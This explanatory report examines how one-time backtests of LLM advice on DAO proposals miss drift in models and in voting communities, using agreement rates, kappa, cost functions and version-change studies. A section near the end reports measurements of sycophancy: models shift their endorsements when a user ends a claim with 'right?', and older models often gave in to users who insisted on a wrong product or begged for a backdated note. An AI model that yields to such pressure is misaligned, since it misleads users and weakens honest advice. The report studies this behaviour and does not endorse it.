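# What one-time evaluations of AI decision support miss when models and communities change

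## What does a one-time evaluation of AI decision support assume?

AI decision support is software that recommends a decision, which people, or rules that people have set, then accept or reject. Much of it now runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a large amount of text to continue the text it is given. An LLM can turn a long funding request into a recommended yes or no with reasons. Developers often test such a system once. They give it a set of past cases, compare its recommendations with what people decided, and publish the share that matched. A one-time evaluation is a test at a single date on a fixed set of cases. It is also a backtest if the outcomes already existed when the test ran. In a prospective test, the tester records the system's answer before the outcome exists.

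The published share describes one system and one group of people at one moment, but people usually rely on it for later decisions. By then, the provider may have changed the model, and the group's members, business or views may have changed too.

Decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) are convenient for studying this problem. A DAO is a group that governs shared software or funds by recorded votes, usually weighted by the tokens each member holds. As Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DAO-AI*, the proposal texts, votes, timestamps and outcomes are all public, so an outsider can test an AI system on the same decisions the members faced.

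### How a proposal becomes a decision

A DAO keeps its rules in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, and a DAO's tokens are tradable units on such a ledger. Aave, one of the larger DAOs, runs a lending business this way, and Uniswap runs an exchange.

Suppose a developer wants a lending DAO to pay for a tool that warns borrowers when their collateral runs low. In the process that Capponi and colleagues describe, an eligible member (a token holder, or a delegate who votes for token holders) submits the proposal, and the community debates it in a public forum. The developer may cut the budget in response. Members then vote, often on Snapshot, a platform that counts votes outside the blockchain. The proposal passes only if enough voting power takes part (the quorum) and enough of it is in favour (the approval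 threshold). A smart contract then pays the developer automatically, although some DAOs first allow a period in which members can appeal or leave.

When votes are weighted by tokens, the result can differ greatly from a headcount. If one fund votes yes with 600,000 tokens and 100 members with 4,000 tokens each vote no, the proposal passes with 60% of the tokens and 1% of the voters. *QOC DAO* (Jansen and Verdot, 2025) cites analyses in which fewer than ten actors hold over half the voting power in many DAOs, and Capponi and colleagues cite research that often puts turnout well below 10% of eligible members. A result taken as the community's judgment may therefore reflect only the few accounts that happened to vote that week.

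An AI recommendation can enter a decision at several points. In the design by Jansen and Verdot, AI agents stand in for stakeholder groups and score "yes" and "no" from 0 to 100 on criteria such as technical feasibility and return on investment. The software multiplies each score by the weight of its criterion, adds up the results and shows the option with the higher total to members, who then approve or reject the proposal. Jansen and Verdot also sketch a later stage in which the total takes effect without human review, so nobody would be there to notice that an evaluation was outdated.

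DAO-AI, a system built by Capponi and colleagues, starts from the web address of a Snapshot proposal. It collects the proposal's text, the forum discussion, the course of the vote, market prices and similar past proposals, and passes them to an LLM, which returns one option and a justification. The team ran it once as the proposal opened and once at the end of voting. The late run's inputs include vote tallies, which are not available to a member who wants advice before the vote opens. The team instructed the LLM to choose the option that best serves the organization's long-term growth, not to forecast the vote. A high match with the members' decisions is therefore evidence that the system resembles them, not that it advises them well.

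### What stands behind a model name

The LLM usually runs on a provider's computers. The DAO's software sends a request containing a model name, the instructions, the proposal and perhaps some settings. The provider's computer uses the model's weights, a very large set of numbers produced by training, to calculate a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. A sampling step picks one, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Because sampling involves chance, identical requests can produce different answers even when nothing in the service has changed.

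Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that updates to the software around a model, including the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour while the weights stay the same. A service can also combine several models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5 combined a fast model with a slower reasoning model, and a router chose between them by the type and difficulty of the conversation. OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as users switching models, and smaller versions took over once a user hit the usage limit. With this setup, the same proposal submitted twice in one afternoon could go to two different models.

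The model name in a request affects whether a test can be repeated on the same model. A dated version is a model offered under a name that is meant to always serve the same model. OpenAI's *GPT-5* page for developers lists one, gpt-5-2025-08-07, and says such snapshots keep performance and behaviour consistent. A moving name is one that the provider may point at a newer version. Google, for example, changes the model behind gemini-flash-latest with every new release of that variation and promises two weeks' notice by email. Google's log shows that the name moved to one model on 21 January 2026 and to another on 19 May. OpenAI's *Changelog* has four entries between 5 May and 6 August 2026 that record releases or updates of the model behind chat-latest.

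A model name's appearance doesn't reliably show whether the name is fixed or moving. At Anthropic, claude-sonnet-4-5 is a moving name and claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed one, because the company stopped putting dates in its fixed names between the two. This report counts claude-sonnet-4-6 as a dated version even though its name has no date. A fixed name can also start pointing to a different model. Google gives gemini-3.5-flash as its example of a stable name and says stable models "usually don't change", but on 8 October 2026 it deprecated that model and began routing requests for it to gemini-3.6-flash.

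### The agreement rate, and the two things it depends on

The usual score is the agreement rate, the share of decisions on which the AI's recommendation matches what the community decided. To see what can move it, write m for the model service, including everything between request and answer, and C for the community. C has two parts: the stream of proposals that reach a vote, and the rule by which the community judges them, meaning the chance that it would approve a given proposal. Then

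A(m, C) = Σ P(x) · Pr[ m(x) = y(x) ]

where the sum runs over all possible proposals x, P(x) is the probability that x is the next to arrive, m(x) is the AI's recommendation and y(x) is the community's decision. A(m, C) is the expected match on a proposal drawn from that stream. A backtest estimates it by counting matches and dividing by the number of cases.

Evaluators must choose what counts as a match. Capponi and colleagues compare the recommendation with the final outcome. They also compute the share of voting power and the share of individual voters that matched the recommendation. For the borrower-warning tool above, a recommended "yes" would score 1 on the first measure, 0.6 on the second and about 0.01 on the third. Below, y(x) is the final outcome.

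A one-time evaluation estimates A(m₀, C₀), the agreement between the model and the community at the time of the test. Its user needs A(mₜ, Cₜ), the agreement at the later time t when they receive the advice. Anyone who uses the first number as the second assumes that neither m nor C has changed in a way that matters. Jansen and Verdot at least acknowledge, among their limitations, that they assume static model behaviour.

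Statisticians distinguish several ways in which C can drift, and they call for different remedies.

The inputs can change while the way they are judged stays the same (covariate shift). For example, a DAO that mostly voted on lending parameters might start to receive many grant requests, which the AI is worse at judging. In the data of Capponi and colleagues, the AI matched the outcome on about 94% of two-option votes but only about 80% of votes with more options, which made up 13% of the sample. If they had made up 40%, the same accuracy on each type of vote would have produced an overall rate of about 89% instead of 92.5%.

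The base rate can also change, so that fewer proposals are approved even though approved and rejected proposals each look much as they did before (label shift). A well-publicized grant round, for example, might attract many more weak applications of a familiar sort. The effect can be large because models make different kinds of mistakes. In the backtest by Jansen and Verdot, a DAO called PowerDAO had accepted 70 of 102 proposals and rejected 32. The model they call GPT-4-mini matched 56 of the acceptances and 12 of the rejections, while GPT-5 matched 24 and 29. Overall, GPT-4-mini agreed with the DAO 67% of the time and GPT-5 52%. If those hit rates stayed the same but the share of approvals fell from 69% to 50%, GPT-4-mini's agreement would drop to 59% and GPT-5's would rise to 62%. The order flips at an approval rate of about 54%. That exact figure is unreliable because it rests on only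 32 rejections, but the direction of the change follows from GPT-4-mini's tendency to approve and GPT-5's tendency to reject.

The third kind, concept drift, is a change in the relation between input and outcome. The same grant request that would have passed last year now fails, perhaps because the treasury has shrunk or a large holder has sold out. This kind is the hardest of the three to correct for. After a change in inputs or base rate, an analyst can often correct an old score by reweighting, as in the two calculations above, provided the old test included enough of the cases that have become common. After concept drift, the old verdicts are out of date, so reweighting does not help and the analyst has to wait for new verdicts. The approval rate alone does not show which kind of change has occurred, because approvals can fall when proposals get worse or when voters get stricter.

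A service change lies on the other side of the formula. It is any change in what the service returns for the same input, whatever the cause: new weights, new hidden instructions from the provider, different routing, different hardware. The community may be exactly as it was. The gap between the score in hand and the score one needs can then be split:

A(mₜ, Cₜ) − A(m₀, C₀) = [A(mₜ, C₀) − A(m₀, C₀)] + [A(mₜ, Cₜ) − A(mₜ, C₀)]

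The first bracket measures the effect of changes in the service, and anyone who kept the old cases can estimate it by running them through the service again today. The second measures the effect of changes in the community, and estimating it requires new decisions from the community. The two effects can have opposite signs, so the agreement rate can stay steady even when both the service and the community have changed. The split also assumes that the community changes independently of the AI. If members start to vote as the AI recommends, this feedback makes Cₜ depend partly on m.

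### Why people test once, and when that is enough

Cost and time explain much of the reliance on backtests. The 102 PowerDAO decisions span 27 December 2023 to 12 September 2025, about five a month. A backtest can cover them as fast as the provider returns answers, whereas a prospective test of the same size in that DAO would take more than twenty months. Few models would stay unchanged for that long. Google made gemini-3.5-flash generally available on 19 May 2026 and was redirecting its traffic by 8 October, a period in which PowerDAO would hold about 23 votes at its earlier pace.

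A fixed set of cases also makes results comparable. Jansen and Verdot tested three models on the same 102 proposals, so differences in difficulty cannot explain why the models scored differently. Others can in principle repeat the test, since the votes are public. In practice, this depends on whether the model is still available under its name and whether users can control sampling, which some providers are restricting. In July 2026, Google deprecated temperature, top_p and top_k, the settings users had adjusted to control sampling.

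The assumption is sometimes harmless. A claim about the past, such as which of three models agreed more often with these 102 decisions, does not require stability. A group that stores a model's weights and runs them on its own machines with unchanged software has removed most of the risk from changes in the service. The risk from changes in the community is small where a written rule settles the decision, such as a formula that sets a lending limit from a price history, and where only weeks separate the test from the use.

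Other conclusions can still hold after some change, because the amount of change limits how far the agreement rate can have moved. If today's service gives a different recommendation on 2% of proposals, this can have moved the agreement rate by at most 2 percentage points, since each altered recommendation gains or loses at most one match. The same limit applies to the share of proposals that the community would now decide differently. If that share is 3% and the mix of proposals has stayed the same, a true agreement rate of 90% at the time of the test is between 85% and 95% today. That may be good enough for a DAO that wants only a rough first reading of each proposal. Checking the 2% takes one more run over the old cases, but the 3% is harder to check because a community seldom votes twice on the same text.

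## What do one-time tests of AI voters show, and how much depends on when they were run?

Three research teams published tests of AI voters on past DAO decisions in 2025. The best agreement rates they report are 66.7% at PowerDAO, 92.5% across eight large DAOs, and 97% at KlimaDAO, which deals in carbon credits. Each team ran its test once. The PowerDAO results show how much the advice can change when a different model evaluates the same proposals. The results from the eight DAOs are detailed enough to work out what happens when the same model evaluates different proposals.

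### Different models on the same proposals

The blockchain project Waves describes the first DAO on the PowerDAO platform as an investment vehicle. Members who lock up a token called PWR vote on which projects get money, and the goal is to increase the treasury's net asset value by 10%.

Of the three OpenAI models that Jansen and Verdot tested on PowerDAO's decisions, GPT-4-mini agreed with the DAO most often, followed by GPT-5-mini (54.9%) and GPT-5 (52%). The models differed most in how many of the 102 proposals they approved. GPT-4-mini approved 76 (74.5%), GPT-5-mini 40 (39.2%) and GPT-5 27 (26.5%). The DAO itself approved 70 (68.6%).

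Suppose the DAO had relied on GPT-4-mini for advice and then switched to GPT-5. With the same proposals and voters, approvals would fall from 76 to 27, so at least 49 of the 102 recommendations would change. The agreement rate would fall by only about 15 percentage points, from 68 matches to 53, because GPT-5 has 32 fewer matches on proposals that the DAO accepted but 17 more on proposals that it rejected. A team tracking only that rate would not see that a member following the advice had gone from backing about three in four proposals to about one in four.

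These are separate models that users can choose from, not successive updates that a provider made to one service, so the calculation shows how much results can depend on the model but not how much a typical update changes them. The exact models are also hard to identify, because the evaluation section gives no dated versions and OpenAI has offered both a GPT-4o mini and a GPT-4.1 mini.

Jansen and Verdot used McNemar's test to check whether each model's decisions differed significantly from the DAO's. The test ignores the proposals on which the two agree and compares the two kinds of disagreement. If a is the number of proposals that the model approved and the DAO rejected, and d is the number that the model rejected and the DAO accepted, then

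χ² = (a − d)² / (a + d)

For GPT-4-mini, a is 20 and d is 14, which gives 1.06, and a gap of that size is quite likely to arise by chance (p = 0.30). GPT-5-mini (8 and 38) scores 19.57 and GPT-5 (3 and 46) scores 37.73, both with p below 0.00001. The test only detects a lean towards yes or no, so GPT-4-mini's low score doesn't show that it decides like the DAO. It approves about as many proposals as the DAO does, but often different ones. A model that approved 30 proposals the DAO rejected and rejected 30 that the DAO accepted would score zero while disagreeing with the DAO on 60 of the 102.

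Jansen and Pehlke (2025), in *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes*, used the same process to score the same 102 proposals with seven models, including two from Anthropic's Claude family and two with open weights (OSS-20b and OSS-120b). The table below adds two rules that need no AI, and Cohen's kappa, calculated here from the published counts. Kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected if the model approved the same number of proposals at random. A value of 0 means no better than random, and 1 means perfect agreement. The cost column uses the formula from both papers, explained below.

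| Model or rule | Approved (of 102) | Agreement | Kappa | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-20b | 97 | 73.5% | 0.20 | 270 |
| OSS-120b | 87 | 69.6% | 0.18 | 247 |
| *Approve everything* | 102 | 68.6% | 0 | 320 |
| GPT-4-mini | 76 | 66.7% | 0.18 | 214 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46 | 56.9% | 0.17 | 134 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 48 | 54.9% | 0.12 | 154 |
| GPT-5-mini | 40 | 54.9% | 0.17 | 118 |
| GPT-5 | 27 | 52.0% | 0.18 | 76 |
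| *Reject everything* | 0 | 31.4% | 0 | 70 |

The model that agrees most with the DAO approves almost everything. Five of the seven models do worse than a rule that always votes yes, and OSS-120b beats that rule by a single proposal. Kappa barely varies, and is 0.18 for both GPT-4-mini and GPT-5 even though their agreement rates are 15 points apart. The differences in agreement therefore come mostly from how often each model votes yes, and very little from how well it picks out the proposals this DAO liked.

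Jansen and Pehlke conclude that larger, more capable models decide more cautiously. The approval counts fit that conclusion, but seven models, one DAO and one set of instructions are weak evidence for a general rule. GPT-5 may also be better at distinguishing proposals the DAO accepted from those it rejected. It approved 34% of the accepted proposals and 9% of the rejected ones, a gap of 25 points, compared with 18 for GPT-4-mini, though the sample of rejected proposals is small.

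The cost column comes from an argument by Jansen and Verdot that some disagreements matter more than others. Approving a bad investment loses money, whereas rejecting a good one only misses a chance. They therefore charge 1 point for each proposal that the model rejected and the DAO accepted, and 10 points for each one that the model approved and the DAO rejected:

c = d + 10a

This reverses the ranking of their three models, and GPT-5 now has the lowest penalty, at 76. Rejecting every proposal gives a penalty of only 70, but a DAO that did so would never invest in anything. The result depends heavily on the factor of 10, which Jansen and Verdot call subjective. GPT-5 has a lower penalty than GPT-4-mini once a wrong approval counts about 1.9 times as much as a wrong rejection, but it beats rejecting everything only while that ratio is below 8.

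The evaluation pools 20 months of votes into one score per model, so it can't detect the drift in models and governance that Jansen and Verdot list among their limitations. GPT-4-mini might have matched the DAO much more often in early 2024 than in the summer of 2025, and its score would not show the difference.

### Different proposals under the same model

Capponi and colleagues report a 92.5% agreement rate from their run at the end of voting, which used one model, gpt-4o-mini, on 3,383 proposals. Two of the eight DAOs, Balancer and Aura Finance, supplied half of the proposals. Most of the votes were not close. The winning option had 94% of the voting power on average, and 99% in the median vote.

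The average does not show the large differences between types of proposal. Capponi and colleagues split the votes by the number of options and by whether the proposal's text called for a protocol change.

| Type of proposal | Share of sample | Human voters' agreement with outcome | AI's agreement with outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, change | 75.5% | 94.3% | 99.1% |
| Two options, no change | 11.8% | 61.2% | 63.7% |
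| More options, change | 10.6% | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| More options, no change | 2.1% | 42.1% | 35.7% |

The high overall score depends on the first row. Suppose that two-option proposals to change nothing rise from 11.8% to 30% of the votes and replace two-option proposals for change, which fall from 75.5% to 57.3%. If the AI keeps the same hit rate on each type, its overall agreement becomes

0.573 × 99.1% + 0.300 × 63.7% + 0.106 × 89.1% + 0.021 × 35.7% ≈ 86%

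The agreement rate has dropped by more than 6 points, although the model, its instructions and its skill on each type of proposal are unchanged. Each further 10-point shift in the mix of proposals would lower the rate by another 3.5 points. The human voters' average would also fall by about 6 points, so a DAO that tracked only the AI's score could wrongly blame the model for the decline.

It is not entirely clear what the split measures. The note under the table defines it by the content of the proposal, but a caption elsewhere in the paper calls it the "decision direction". If the split follows the result of the vote, the table shows an AI that matches nearly all approvals and misses many rejections. The arithmetic would be the same, but the drop would come from a fall in the DAO's approval rate.

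On the 156 contested votes, where the winning option had at most 60% of the voting power, the AI matched the outcome 54.2% of the time. On those with two options, it matched 58.1%, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. Capponi and colleagues conclude that easy cases don't fully account for the overall result. That is hard to reconcile with the AI's agreement on the remaining votes, which works out at about 94%. Contested votes make up under 5% of the sample, so they hardly affect the average, but they are the votes where advice is most likely to change the result.

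In the contested votes, the option recorded as the outcome had 37% of the voting power on average, while the AI's choice had 45%. If the option with the most voting power always won, the AI's choice could not have the higher average. So some recorded outcomes must come from another rule, such as a quorum that the vote missed, or from errors in the data.

Capponi and colleagues also report that the AI matched outcomes more often than the average human voter did, 92.5% of the time compared with 76.6%. The size of that lead depends on how the results are averaged. The human figure is an average over voters, who each chose which proposals to vote on, while the AI's figure is an average over all proposals. Weighting the human column of the table by the number of proposals raises the human figure to 88.1%, which cuts the lead from 16 points to about 4. On their token-weighted measure, the AI scores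 91.2% and human voters 90.8%.

Timing within a vote mattered less. The run at the opening of each proposal, without forum discussion or vote tallies, matched 91.7% of outcomes. The later run changed the recommendation on 134 proposals, about 4%, for a net gain of roughly 26 matches. Both runs are backtests, and the model may have seen some of the outcomes in its training data. The later run is an even weaker measure of skill, because by the end of a vote anyone can predict nearly every outcome by reading the tally.

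### Measured and simulated results at KlimaDAO

Chen, Hsu and Tsai (2025) report the highest agreement rate, in *Intelligent Decentralized Governance*. They gave an LLM the text of each KlimaDAO proposal, four charts of economic indicators and the result of the previous community vote, and asked it to reason step by step towards a recommendation. It matched the DAO on 63 of 65 proposals, or 97%. They give a 95% confidence interval of 92.9% to 100%, but the two mismatches rule out perfect agreement on these votes. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable for proportions near 100%, runs from about 89% to 99%.

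The system writes separate recommendations for long-term holders and short-term traders, and these can conflict. In the example Chen and colleagues print, it advises holders to choose option A and traders to choose option B. They don't explain which of the two recommendations they compared with the vote. They also don't name the LLM, so the article alone isn't enough to check whether today's version would still score 97%.

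Two annotators scored the AI's actual explanations for clarity, and 69.2% received at least 4 points out of 6, compared with 52.3% under a general-purpose prompt. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 35% improvement, although the two percentages give a relative increase of 32%. Although the AI matched the vote 97% of the time, they also found errors in about a third of its explanations (21 of 65), such as wrong economic figures or contradictory steps. Without step-by-step reasoning, the number was 39. They say most of the remaining errors were small numerical slips that did not affect the judgment.

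The claim that AI explanations would raise turnout by 40% is a projection, because no voter saw an explanation. Chen and colleagues took members who had voted before but skipped the current vote, and assumed that all of them would read the AI's explanation on proposals where forum sentiment was clear and that 60% of them would then vote. The projected increase is always two thirds of that assumed rate, so it ranged from 33.3% at a rate of 50% to 46.7% at a rate of 70%. They based the 60% on a correlation between clearer forum sentiment and higher turnout, which doesn't show how absent voters would respond to a text written by an AI.

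Later papers have repeated these results in broader terms. Jansen and Verdot cite the turnout and clarity figures as promising, although they say that the turnout figure comes from simulations. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of AI agents and blockchains, concludes from the DAO-AI results that "current LLMs can already approximate median voter behaviour". The evidence is one configuration of gpt-4o-mini tested on one collection of past votes.

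### How well simple rules would do

Neither Capponi and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report how often an approve-everything rule would have matched the votes. Without that number, 92.5% and 97% are hard to interpret. If KlimaDAO had approved 62 of its 65 proposals, for example, that rule would have scored 95%.

Approval rates in other DAOs suggest that this is a serious concern. In *Democracy for DAOs*, Okutan, Schmid and Pignolet (2025) studied more than 3,000 proposals in 14 DAOs on the Internet Computer blockchain. On average, 96.8% of the participating voting power was in favour. Each DAO rejected fewer than 8% of its non-critical proposals, which cover most routine business, so always voting yes would have matched at least 92% of those decisions.

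The rule would have done worse elsewhere. Okutan and colleagues found that every rejected critical proposal involved a treasury transfer, and that members rejected motions more often than other types of proposal. Motions ask for the community's opinion without triggering any code. No software upgrade in the "harmless" category failed in any of the 14 DAOs. An AI that strongly tends to approve proposals could therefore score very well in a year of upgrades and routine changes, then poorly once members began to argue about spending.

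Copying the proposer's vote may be another strong rule. Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier (2026), in *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance*, analysed 127,281 Snapshot proposals from 2020 to 2023. Options that the proposer voted for received a share of the voting power 58.8 percentage points higher than otherwise similar options. The advantage was 27.1 points for options that expressed approval and 7.7 points for the option at the top of the list. Balietti and colleagues did not test how well these features predict outcomes, and the proposer's advantage was smaller in the largest lending and exchange DAOs, at 27 to 33 points. But the proposer's vote is normally visible while voting is open, so a test of an AI that reads the voting record should at least compare the AI with a rule that copies the proposer.

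### Why agreement is not decision quality

A good decision is one that serves the organization's goals, and a vote can fail to do that. For yes-or-no decisions, the agreement rate does put a limit on how different the AI's quality can be from the DAO's. The two can differ in quality only on proposals where they disagree. If A is the agreement rate and Q is the share of decisions that are good, then

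|Q(AI) − Q(DAO)| ≤ 1 − A

Suppose a DAO decides well 80% of the time and an AI agrees with it on 92.5% of yes-or-no votes. The AI then decides well between 72.5% and 87.5% of the time. When agreement is this high, the AI is about as good as the DAO, however good or bad that is. The range is much wider when agreement is low. If PowerDAO decided well in 60% of its votes, GPT-5, which agreed with it 52% of the time, could have decided well in anywhere from 12% to 92% of them.

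DAO votes may not be a good standard. In the data of Balietti and colleagues, part of the proposer's advantage comes from the proposer's own tokens. Where the proposer and others both voted, removing the proposer's voting power reduced the advantage from 45.6 to 29.7 points. The rest came from other voters, who may have judged the proposal on its merits, trusted someone better informed, or followed a visible lead. The study can't separate these explanations, and Balietti and colleagues stress that they measure associations, not causes. Under all three explanations, an AI that learned to defer to proposers would agree more with the votes.

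Some approved proposals were harmful. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared the descriptions of more than 10,000 executed DAO proposals with what their code did. They identified 69 with clear malicious intent, such as code that moved funds or took control in ways the description did not reveal, and another 475 that they call irresponsible. The teams behind the affected projects have confirmed nine of the 69 so far. All of these proposals had passed, so a backtest would count a recommendation to reject any of them as a mistake, and would count an AI as correct if it approved them after reading only their reassuring descriptions.

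The 10:1 cost function has the same weakness because it assumes the DAO was right whenever it penalizes a model for approving what the DAO rejected or rejecting what the DAO approved. Changing the weights changes how heavily the function penalizes each kind of disagreement, but it can't show whether the model or the DAO was right.

To judge the AI's choices by more than votes, Capponi and colleagues checked whether a DAO's token price and the total value deposited in its protocol rose between three days before the vote and three days after it. For proposals where the AI endorsed a two-option change, the price rose 45.9% of the time, against 45.7% for the options that the DAO adopted. They interpret such similar figures as a sign that the AI's decisions are economically valid. But the AI and the DAO chose the same option in 92.5% of cases, so the two groups consist largely of the same proposals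 and would have similar results even if both had chosen badly. The results also differ in the smallest category, multi-option proposals without a change, where the price rose 32.0% of the time after the AI's choices and 47.1% after the DAO's.

A more informative comparison would look at returns on the proposals that PowerDAO accepted, of which GPT-5 would have approved 24 and rejected 46. If the 24 earned clearly higher returns than the 46, GPT-5's advice was useful despite its low agreement rate. If they did no better, following that advice would only have kept money out of equally good investments. The 32 proposals that the DAO turned down are harder to assess because they weren't funded and have no returns to compare.

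## How much do a model's judgments change from one version to the next?

The PowerDAO results compared models that a user can choose between. For a DAO that stays with one product, the relevant comparison is between one version of a model and the next. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, made an early measurement of this kind that later studies still cite as their precedent. They sent the same prompts to the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the two OpenAI models behind ChatGPT at the time. The ways the answers changed are still instructive, though the sizes of the changes are now dated.

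| Task and measure | GPT-4, March → June | GPT-3.5, March → June |
|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite number, correct | 84.0% → 51.1% | 49.6% → 76.2% |
| Counting "happy numbers", correct | 83.6% → 35.2% | 30.6% → 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions, answered | 21.0% → 5.0% | 2.0% → 8.0% |
| Opinion survey questions, answered | 97.6% → 22.1% | up about 2 points |
| Programming problems, code works as delivered | 52.0% → 10.0% | 22.0% → 2.0% |
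| Questions that need several sources, correct | 1.2% → 37.8% | down almost 9 points |
| US medical licensing exam, correct | 86.6% → 82.4% | down 0.8 points |
| Visual puzzles, correct | up about 2 points | up about 2 points |

The prime number test had 1,000 questions, half about primes and half about composites (numbers with a divisor other than 1 and themselves). The prompt asked the model to think step by step before answering yes or no. In March, GPT-4 did so, and its answers averaged 638 characters. In June, it skipped the steps, and its answers averaged 4 characters. It also called 98.7% of the numbers composite, so it was right about half the time.

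Most of the decline came from the missing reasoning steps. When Chen and colleagues asked for a bare yes or no, GPT-4 scored 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June, a drop of less than 9 points, compared with 33 under the longer prompt. GPT-3.5 improved. In March it tended to write "No" first and then reason to the opposite conclusion, so its recorded answer was wrong even when its reasoning was right, but in June it reasoned before answering.

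### A change in behaviour or a loss of capability?

The first version of the paper tested only prime numbers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected in 2023 that such a test can't separate a change in behaviour from a loss of capability. A model that calls every number prime scores 100% on it, and one that calls every number composite scores zero, although neither model can tell primes from composites. In the later figures, the June GPT-4 was right on about 2% of the primes and almost 100% of the composites. A test on primes alone would therefore suggest that it had lost nearly all its ability, while a test on composites alone would suggest that it was close to perfect.

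Adding 500 composites answers part of the objection. A model that always guessed "prime" would now score 50%, so the March version's 84.0% must reflect something more. But it need not reflect much skill at finding divisors. Chen and colleagues drew the composites at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where about two thirds of composites end in an even digit or a 5. Calling every number prime unless it has one of those endings would also score about 84%. The March version did more than check last digits, since its written work shows it trying one divisor after another, and it reached the right conclusion in seven of the eight cases that Chen and colleagues inspected by hand. But it also made mistakes on harder composites, such as wrongly concluding that 4,323 is not divisible by 3.

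The programming test separates behaviour from capability more clearly. It used 50 recent problems from LeetCode, a website that runs submitted programs against its own tests. The share of GPT-4's programs that worked without editing fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around the code even though the prompt asked for code only. When Chen and colleagues removed everything that wasn't code, the share was 52% for the earlier version and 70% for the June version. GPT-4 had become better at programming, but software that ran its output directly would have broken.

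A DAO that uses an AI for advice is affected whether the model has lost a skill or only changed its behaviour, because the DAO acts on the answers it receives. For example, if its software expects a score from 0 to 100 and a new version puts the score in a sentence, the software may record no score at all, however good the model's judgment is. A clearer prompt or a few lines of code can often restore the old behaviour, but they can't restore a lost skill. The repaired system also needs its own test, because the old agreement rate was measured with the old prompt and model.

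Funding decisions resemble the opinion survey more than the prime-number test, because neither has answers that are correct by definition. The survey used 1,506 questions from public opinion polls, and in June GPT-4 declined to answer most of them, often on the grounds that an AI has no personal opinions. GPT-3.5 answered nearly all of them in both March and June, but 27% of its answers changed. Two runs of the March version disagreed on only 2.8% of the questions, and two runs of the June version on 7.0%, so chance explains only part of that change.

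The overall score on the medical exam, like the agreement rates at PowerDAO, didn't show most of the change. On the exam, new mistakes mostly cancelled out corrected ones. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 0.8 points between the two versions, but 27.9% of its answers changed. GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 4 points, and 12.2% of its answers changed.

### Four open model lines over three generations

A more recent study, *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers more models. It tested three successive generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, four model lines whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 200 questions from each of five benchmarks on truthfulness, social bias and safety, with every question asked in three formats. This produced 180 evaluations and about 36,000 answers.

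A benchmark score moved by an average of 8.0 percentage points, up or down, from one generation to the next. Fan and colleagues simulated generations with the same underlying accuracy to see how much scores might move by chance. The simulated scores moved by 2.2 points. They treat this as a rough guide rather than a formal significance test, because the simulation ignores the fact that the real models all answered the same questions.

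Some updates change scores much more than others. In the published scores, the median change is 5.7 points, and four changes of more than 20 points raise the mean. Mistral's scores changed by 3.7 points on average, not far above the simulated figure, while Qwen's changed by 11.3. Model size can't explain the difference, since all three versions in both lines had about 7 billion weights. The 8-point average is therefore little help to a DAO in predicting how much the next update will change its model's scores.

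Newer versions weren't reliably better, as 19 of the 40 changes between generations were declines. Scores on social bias and safety rose on average, while accuracy on the truthfulness benchmark fell by 3.1 points per generation. One of Qwen's scores on social bias rose from 40.7% to 65.0%, then fell to 43.0%. Testing only the first and third versions would have shown almost no change.

The ranking of the four lines also changed from one generation to the next. The top-scoring line was different in nine out of ten comparisons, and the order of any two lines reversed 55% of the time. Shuffling the lines at random would change the top line 75% of the time and reverse a pair 50% of the time. Four lines are too few for a precise estimate, and many of their scores were only a few points apart, so small changes were enough to reorder them. Still, a DAO that picked the best line from these results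 would have had little reason to expect it to stay the best after the next release.

Some of the change may again reflect differences in behaviour rather than capability. Fan and colleagues cut every answer off after 64 tokens (word fragments), even in the format that asked the model to elaborate first, so a version that writes longer answers could score lower without being less capable. They also ran all models in a compressed form, used their own variants of four of the five benchmarks and tested nothing larger than 12 billion weights. They do not claim that the 8-point figure applies to larger models or to commercial services.

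### How newer models respond to a user who wants agreement

A backtest puts each proposal to the model in neutral terms, but a member who supports a proposal may ask about it in a way that invites agreement. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) measured how much the wording matters across four years of releases. He gave 45 models 20 choices between two defensible options, such as renting or buying a home. He presented each choice once as a neutral question and once as a statement favoring one option and ending in "right?", then counted how often the model endorsed that option under each wording.

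In every model line, the effect of "right?" reversed between earlier and later generations. In OpenAI's GPT line, it went from raising endorsements by 4 percentage points to lowering them by 28. The effect went from +7 to −32 points in Anthropic's Claude line and from +16 to −11 in Qwen. Two models released during the study also fit the trend.

Suppose a model endorses 60 of 100 grant requests when a DAO's members ask neutrally. If the GPT figures carried over to grants, members who ended their question with "right?" would get 64 endorsements from the early version and 32 from the late one. A backtest with neutral prompts would not show these differences.

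The newer models flatter less, but the reversal is hard to call an improvement. A model that judged only the options would show an effect of zero, and −28 is further from zero than +4. The newer models are also still sensitive to wording. When Parikh replaced "right?" with "maybe?", all 45 models agreed more often than they did with the neutral question, by 19.6 points on average. He notes that "maybe?" also weakens the claim itself, which could explain part of the difference.

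A second test by Parikh gives clearer evidence of progress, because giving in was plainly wrong in some of its scenes. In one, a user insists that 5 × 9 is 54 and becomes contemptuous, and in another, a user begs for a backdated doctor's note. Among 38 models, the oldest third gave in 43% of the time, compared with 23% for models released since mid-2025. How a model resisted depended more on the company than on the release date. Anthropic's models tended to name the user's feelings and offer an alternative, while Google's tended to cite their own nature or rules. So a DAO that upgrades to a newer model from the same company may get firmer advice in a familiar style.

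These trends are observational, and newer models also differ from older ones in size and training. Parikh used one wording for each test and turned off the models' reasoning where he could, so a DAO that runs a model with reasoning on might see smaller or larger effects.

### Moral and political judgments

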